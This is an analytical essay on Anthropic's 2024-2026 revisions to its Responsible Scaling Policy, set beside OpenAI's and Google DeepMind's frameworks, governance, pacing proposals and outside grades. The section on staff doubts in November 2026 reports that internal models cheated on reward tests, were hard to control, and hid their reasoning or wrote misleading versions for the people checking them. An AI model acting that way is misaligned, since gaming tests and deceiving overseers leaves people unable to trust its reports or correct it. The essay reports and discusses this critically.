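Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic matched levels of dangerous capability to sets of safeguards, which it called AI Safety Levels. If it couldn't have the next set ready before a model reached the next level, it would pause, even if OpenAI carried on.

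Anthropic replaced this promise in February 2026. The July update of the new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two lists differ most for AI that could automate AI research. The industry list includes making a strong argument that even well-resourced states won't be able to cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. Anthropic's own list includes ambitious research projects on security, detailed logs of its AI development and regular tests of Claude's behaviour. Security research is useful, but a company can complete it and still not be secure.

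Anthropic still promises to delay such a model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay for as long as it keeps a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong case for that model's safety, and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse than theirs.

A single careless competitor close behind Anthropic rules out both situations. If Anthropic had three close rivals, each with an independent 70% chance of being able to make a strong safety case, there would be only a 34% chance that all three could (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). In the other 66% of cases, Anthropic would have made no firm promise to delay. It says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases these promises don't cover, but readers can't hold it to that.

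### The reasons for the change

Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the promise is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. It argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet, so it withdrew the promise to avoid a possible future loss rather than in response to one it had already suffered.

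When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that part of its original plan had failed. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its tests gave unclear results. Claude passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't prove from those tests that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they finished. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

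Some of the safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which judged that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the problem rather than defining its future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, though it could also have kept the promise and accepted that it might have to stop.

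Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company as abandoning many commitments, "including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous". Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change from inside Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the beginning and prefers goals that the company tries to reach. He wasn't at Anthropic when it made the commitments.

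The old promise was less absolute than either side suggests. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. The 2026 revision made this exception the basis of the policy.

Anthropic had already made smaller changes, and it has added some new checks since.

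| Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Lengthened the interval for full testing of a model's accumulated improvements from three months to six |
| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one |
| May 2025 | Stopped requiring its level 3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state |
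| February 2026 | Replaced the promise to pause, and began requiring regular risk reports |
| April 2026 | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of those reports and approve the reviewers |
| July 2026 | Required itself to disclose every redaction, but limited guaranteed access to the full reports to at least 200 employees |

The May 2025 change looks bad because Anthropic relaxed its level 3 security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under that standard. Its explanation is still plausible. The main danger at that level was that large numbers of people would trick the model into helping with weapons, and better protection against dishonest employees would do little to prevent that.

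The risk reports are a real gain because they let outsiders see more of Anthropic's reasoning. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish its view of how dangerous its models are, including powerful ones it uses only internally. If it justifies going ahead mainly because other developers' models are dangerous too, both its board and the trust must approve the report. In exchange, Anthropic has given up a strict rule that it wrote itself and judged its own compliance with.

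The policy's strictest requirements depend on a threshold that is hard to measure. Anthropic would cross it if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI had plausibly helped to double the rate of progress. If developers normally make training nine times more effective in a year, through more compute and better methods, doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, making training 81 times (9 × 9) more effective.

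In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, so AI would not cross it if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. METR's October finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier seems close to that threshold. But the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to research, which may differ from the rate a year earlier.

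### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, barred the company from releasing a model if the risk remained high after safeguards. The April 2025 version added an exception that allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it, and stay more protective than the other developer. If a rival's model already helps anyone who asks to make a dangerous virus, a stricter filter on ChatGPT may prevent few attacks. But staying more protective than the other developer is a low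 standard when that developer has almost no safeguards. If several companies adopted the same rule, one release without safeguards could allow all of them to lower theirs.

Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in February 2025, when it described some of its framework's protections as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. That month Google also withdrew a public pledge not to build AI for weapons. Demis Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing Google's new principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. When he and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google, they had asked for a ban on military use.

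By February 2026 all three developers had therefore made some of their safety measures depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic had a version of this exception in its policy before OpenAI did, so it was not a holdout that finally gave in. Companies under the same competitive pressure would be expected to adopt similar policies, though all three could also have sincerely reached the same conclusion about what one company can achieve.

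### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic says it may sometimes put safety before its shareholders' profits, and shareholders have little power to stop it. According to its October prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the seven founders set up holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The founders could therefore outvote investors on these matters even if those investors owned every ordinary share.

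The founders' votes also elect three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints and can remove the other four, so the founders don't formally control the board. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Employees other than the founders receive a separate class of share that lets them vote only on limited matters. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. He also thought the trust looked well suited to governing a company but not to judging AI safety.

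Neither the trust nor the board normally decides whether to release a model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), found nothing in the prospectus that clearly required Anthropic to leave such decisions to the board. Under the July safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is good enough and on any plans that follow from it. If the trustees thought a release was reckless, they could replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive. This would be a slow way to stop a launch and would probably work only as a threat.

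OpenAI has given its safety committee a more direct veto. The chief executive decides whether a model is safe enough, but the committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation, can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety standards. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, which may make them reluctant to use the veto. OpenAI has tried to reduce this conflict of interest by keeping the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, off the commercial board.

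As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also consider the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), illustrated why this matters with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had distrusted Musk, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the effect on everyone else.

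The law allows directors to consider safety but does little to make them do so. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance safety and other interests, so a member of the public who fears Anthropic's next model can't. Courts also defer to a decision if the directors were informed, had no personal conflict and reached a result that a sensible person could accept. Releasing a risky model and withholding it could both meet that standard.

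This structure protects Anthropic from hostile investors better than it protects the public from Anthropic's founders. It also leaves founders and employees with a financial interest in the company, since most of them own ordinary shares. In 2023 OpenAI's employees had no vote in Sam Altman's dismissal, but their threat to leave reversed it.

### What Anthropic told investors

Mowshowitz read the prospectus as an attempt to present Anthropic as a normal business with a grand mission. He thought it downplayed both the danger and Anthropic's "willingness to pay real costs for safety". The prospectus only briefly mentioned catastrophe on the scale that worries Anthropic's staff. He also concluded that Anthropic would act alone in accepting embedded evaluators but not in slowing its development.

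Lawyers write a prospectus to avoid later complaints from shareholders, so it is a poor guide to a company's private intentions. But the same concern gives Anthropic a reason to warn investors clearly about expensive safety decisions. If it later held back a model for a year, shareholders might complain that it had not warned them this could happen, even though its business plan depended on AI improving AI.

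According to ABC News, the company has also promised to give at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Neither promise conflicts with selling as much AI as possible, and a higher share price makes both gifts worth more. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

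### Pacing the frontier

Amodei's proposal for "pacing the frontier" is the best current evidence of which sacrifices Anthropic will make on its own. He defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and to let outsiders confirm it, without stopping training or technical progress. A pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because, he wrote, trying to solve the safety problems of advanced AI on the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he thought an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

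He proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed itself to only one of them alone.

| Step | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents | Anthropic, without waiting for others |
| Agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government support where competition law gets in the way |
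| Seek an agreement that includes authoritarian countries | Governments |

In June, Anthropic had set a similarly demanding condition for a full pause. It wanted several well-resourced developers "in multiple countries" to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). That week, OpenAI gave a different answer to a related question, arguing that democratic governments must set the rules, "not private companies acting alone" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

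Anthropic went further on its own in November. Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the law Amodei wants would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

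If a company finishes a new model every 90 days, a 14-day wait leaves 76 days in which that model can help build its successor, a 60-day wait leaves 30, and a 90-day wait leaves none. Anthropic has therefore accepted a mild limit alone and wants the stricter one to apply to everyone. That fits its argument about acting alone, but a company that wanted credit for restraint while giving up little would do the same.

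Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement, having fallen below their $83 offer price the week before. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise is only weak evidence that shareholders will tolerate a delay of this size, and it doesn't show how they would react to a delay of a year.

Rod Trent, a technology blogger, sees the whole proposal as self-interested. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), he wrote that slowing the frontier "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". A common speed limit would help whoever was ahead when it began, because followers would have less chance to overtake. But Anthropic was roughly level with OpenAI that autumn, and it took its November steps without any promise that OpenAI would do the same.

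The companies have also begun discussing what they would limit. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published figures for his company's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it for particular tasks. He proposed that each developer adopt limits based partly on this measure and not cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan replied in December by publishing Anthropic's figures. He thought loss was a useful research tool but had drawbacks as a limit. It leaves out the later training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems by trial and error, so a company could obey a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable.

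Sharing these figures gave each company's competitors information that developers usually keep secret. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also published internal measurements of how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its compute. However, the redactions in METR's October assessment show that a company can invite outside review and still control much of what the public learns, although METR was free to publish its main conclusions.

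### Staff doubts in November 2026

The companies' own employees have the best view of their conduct. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. These people said that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely.

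Part of the problem comes from training by trial and error. A model that gets a reward for passing a test may learn to cheat on it, and a more capable model finds better ways to cheat. Researchers used to catch some of this cheating by reading the reasoning a model wrote before answering. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people checking.

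Some employees thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety, and some said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson cited the delay in training a recent model, which gave the company more time for security work.

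Two dozen anonymous sources can't establish how many employees hold these views, and worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. The companies had also withheld the models in question, as the worried employees wanted. But a company may still benefit commercially from a model it withholds from customers. If the model speeds up research on the next one, the company might gain more by keeping it from competitors than by selling it, so limits on internal use are a better test of restraint than a delayed release.

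Staff have also voiced their concerns publicly. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatures on July's staff statement, lists 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Anthropic supplied almost half the signatures despite being much smaller than Google, which suggests that concern about AI's dangers is still common among Anthropic's staff. Signing was safe for many of them because Amodei also signed. A signature is weaker evidence of an employee's commitment than willingness to oppose a release that managers want.

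### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence under current conditions, publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades AI developers. For the December 2025 edition, it collected public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire and organised them into 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and current harms. Eight independent experts then graded eight companies.

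| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |

The other five companies in the December 2025 edition, including Meta and xAI, received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

All three safety-focused developers got better grades in 2025 than in 2024, which doesn't fit a simple pattern of decline. But the institute changed its indicators and some of its reviewers between editions, so a company's grade could rise without any change in its conduct. The index also rewards disclosure, so a company that publishes a detailed safety policy can earn a good grade before it has had to give anything up to follow that policy. Anthropic received its C+ two months before it dropped the promise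 to pause, so the grade doesn't reflect the most important change in its policy.

### Testing the charge of drift

Each of the three developers has both accepted some costs for safety and loosened or broken some commitments.

| Developer | Restraint with a cost | Commitment dropped or loosened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Withheld Mythos Preview from general sale, refused the Pentagon's terms and delayed training | Its promise to pause alone if safeguards weren't ready |
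| OpenAI | Paused training after the attack on Hugging Face and limited access to its strongest hacking abilities | Its fixed safeguards, the word "safely" in its mission and a pledge of compute for safety research |
| Google DeepMind | Offered Gemini 4 Carbon to selected defenders first | Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons |

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI smarter than people, a promise it could have kept without anyone else's help. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that, and OpenAI broke up the team that month. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, resigned, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and then joined Anthropic. No rival's behaviour made the promise impossible or pointless, so the most natural explanation is that OpenAI's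 managers cared more about other uses for the computers.

There is less evidence that Anthropic's aims have changed. If it had come to care only about profit, it would have had little reason to refuse the Pentagon and lose, by its own account, billions of dollars in business. Its views on slowing down have also moved in both directions. In February it decided that it couldn't promise to pause alone, and in September it decided that the industry had to slow down, an idea Amodei had seen little use for in 2023. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

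A change of judgement explains part of the February revision well. Anthropic learned that its tests couldn't settle whether a model was dangerous and that the federal government wasn't about to act. But the basic difficulty with pausing alone was already obvious in 2023, and by then Anthropic's founders had spent years worrying about racing. The change of judgement also doesn't explain everything Anthropic dropped. If some safeguards were impossible for one company, Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause for the safeguards it could build by itself.

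The promise was probably never very credible. Anthropic left the later safety levels mostly undefined, decided for itself whether a model had reached them, and could rewrite the policy whenever its board agreed. Nobody outside the company could punish it for doing so. Anthropic also believed that dropping out would leave AI to less careful developers, and a company that believes this will find reasons not to stop, even if its staff are sincere.

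Commercial pressure can weaken a safety commitment without changing what anyone at the company wants. As rivals advance, pausing development would lose the company more revenue and also seems less useful, so continuing starts to look like the responsible choice. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company continued for safety or for revenue, and the people who made the decision may not be able to tell either.

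The broken promise also makes the influence Anthropic gained from it less valuable. Recruits, legislators and other companies took the 2023 policy as evidence that a developer could bind itself to stop. Most of the policies that other developers then published also contained conditions for halting development, and those developers can now cite Anthropic's example when they loosen those conditions.
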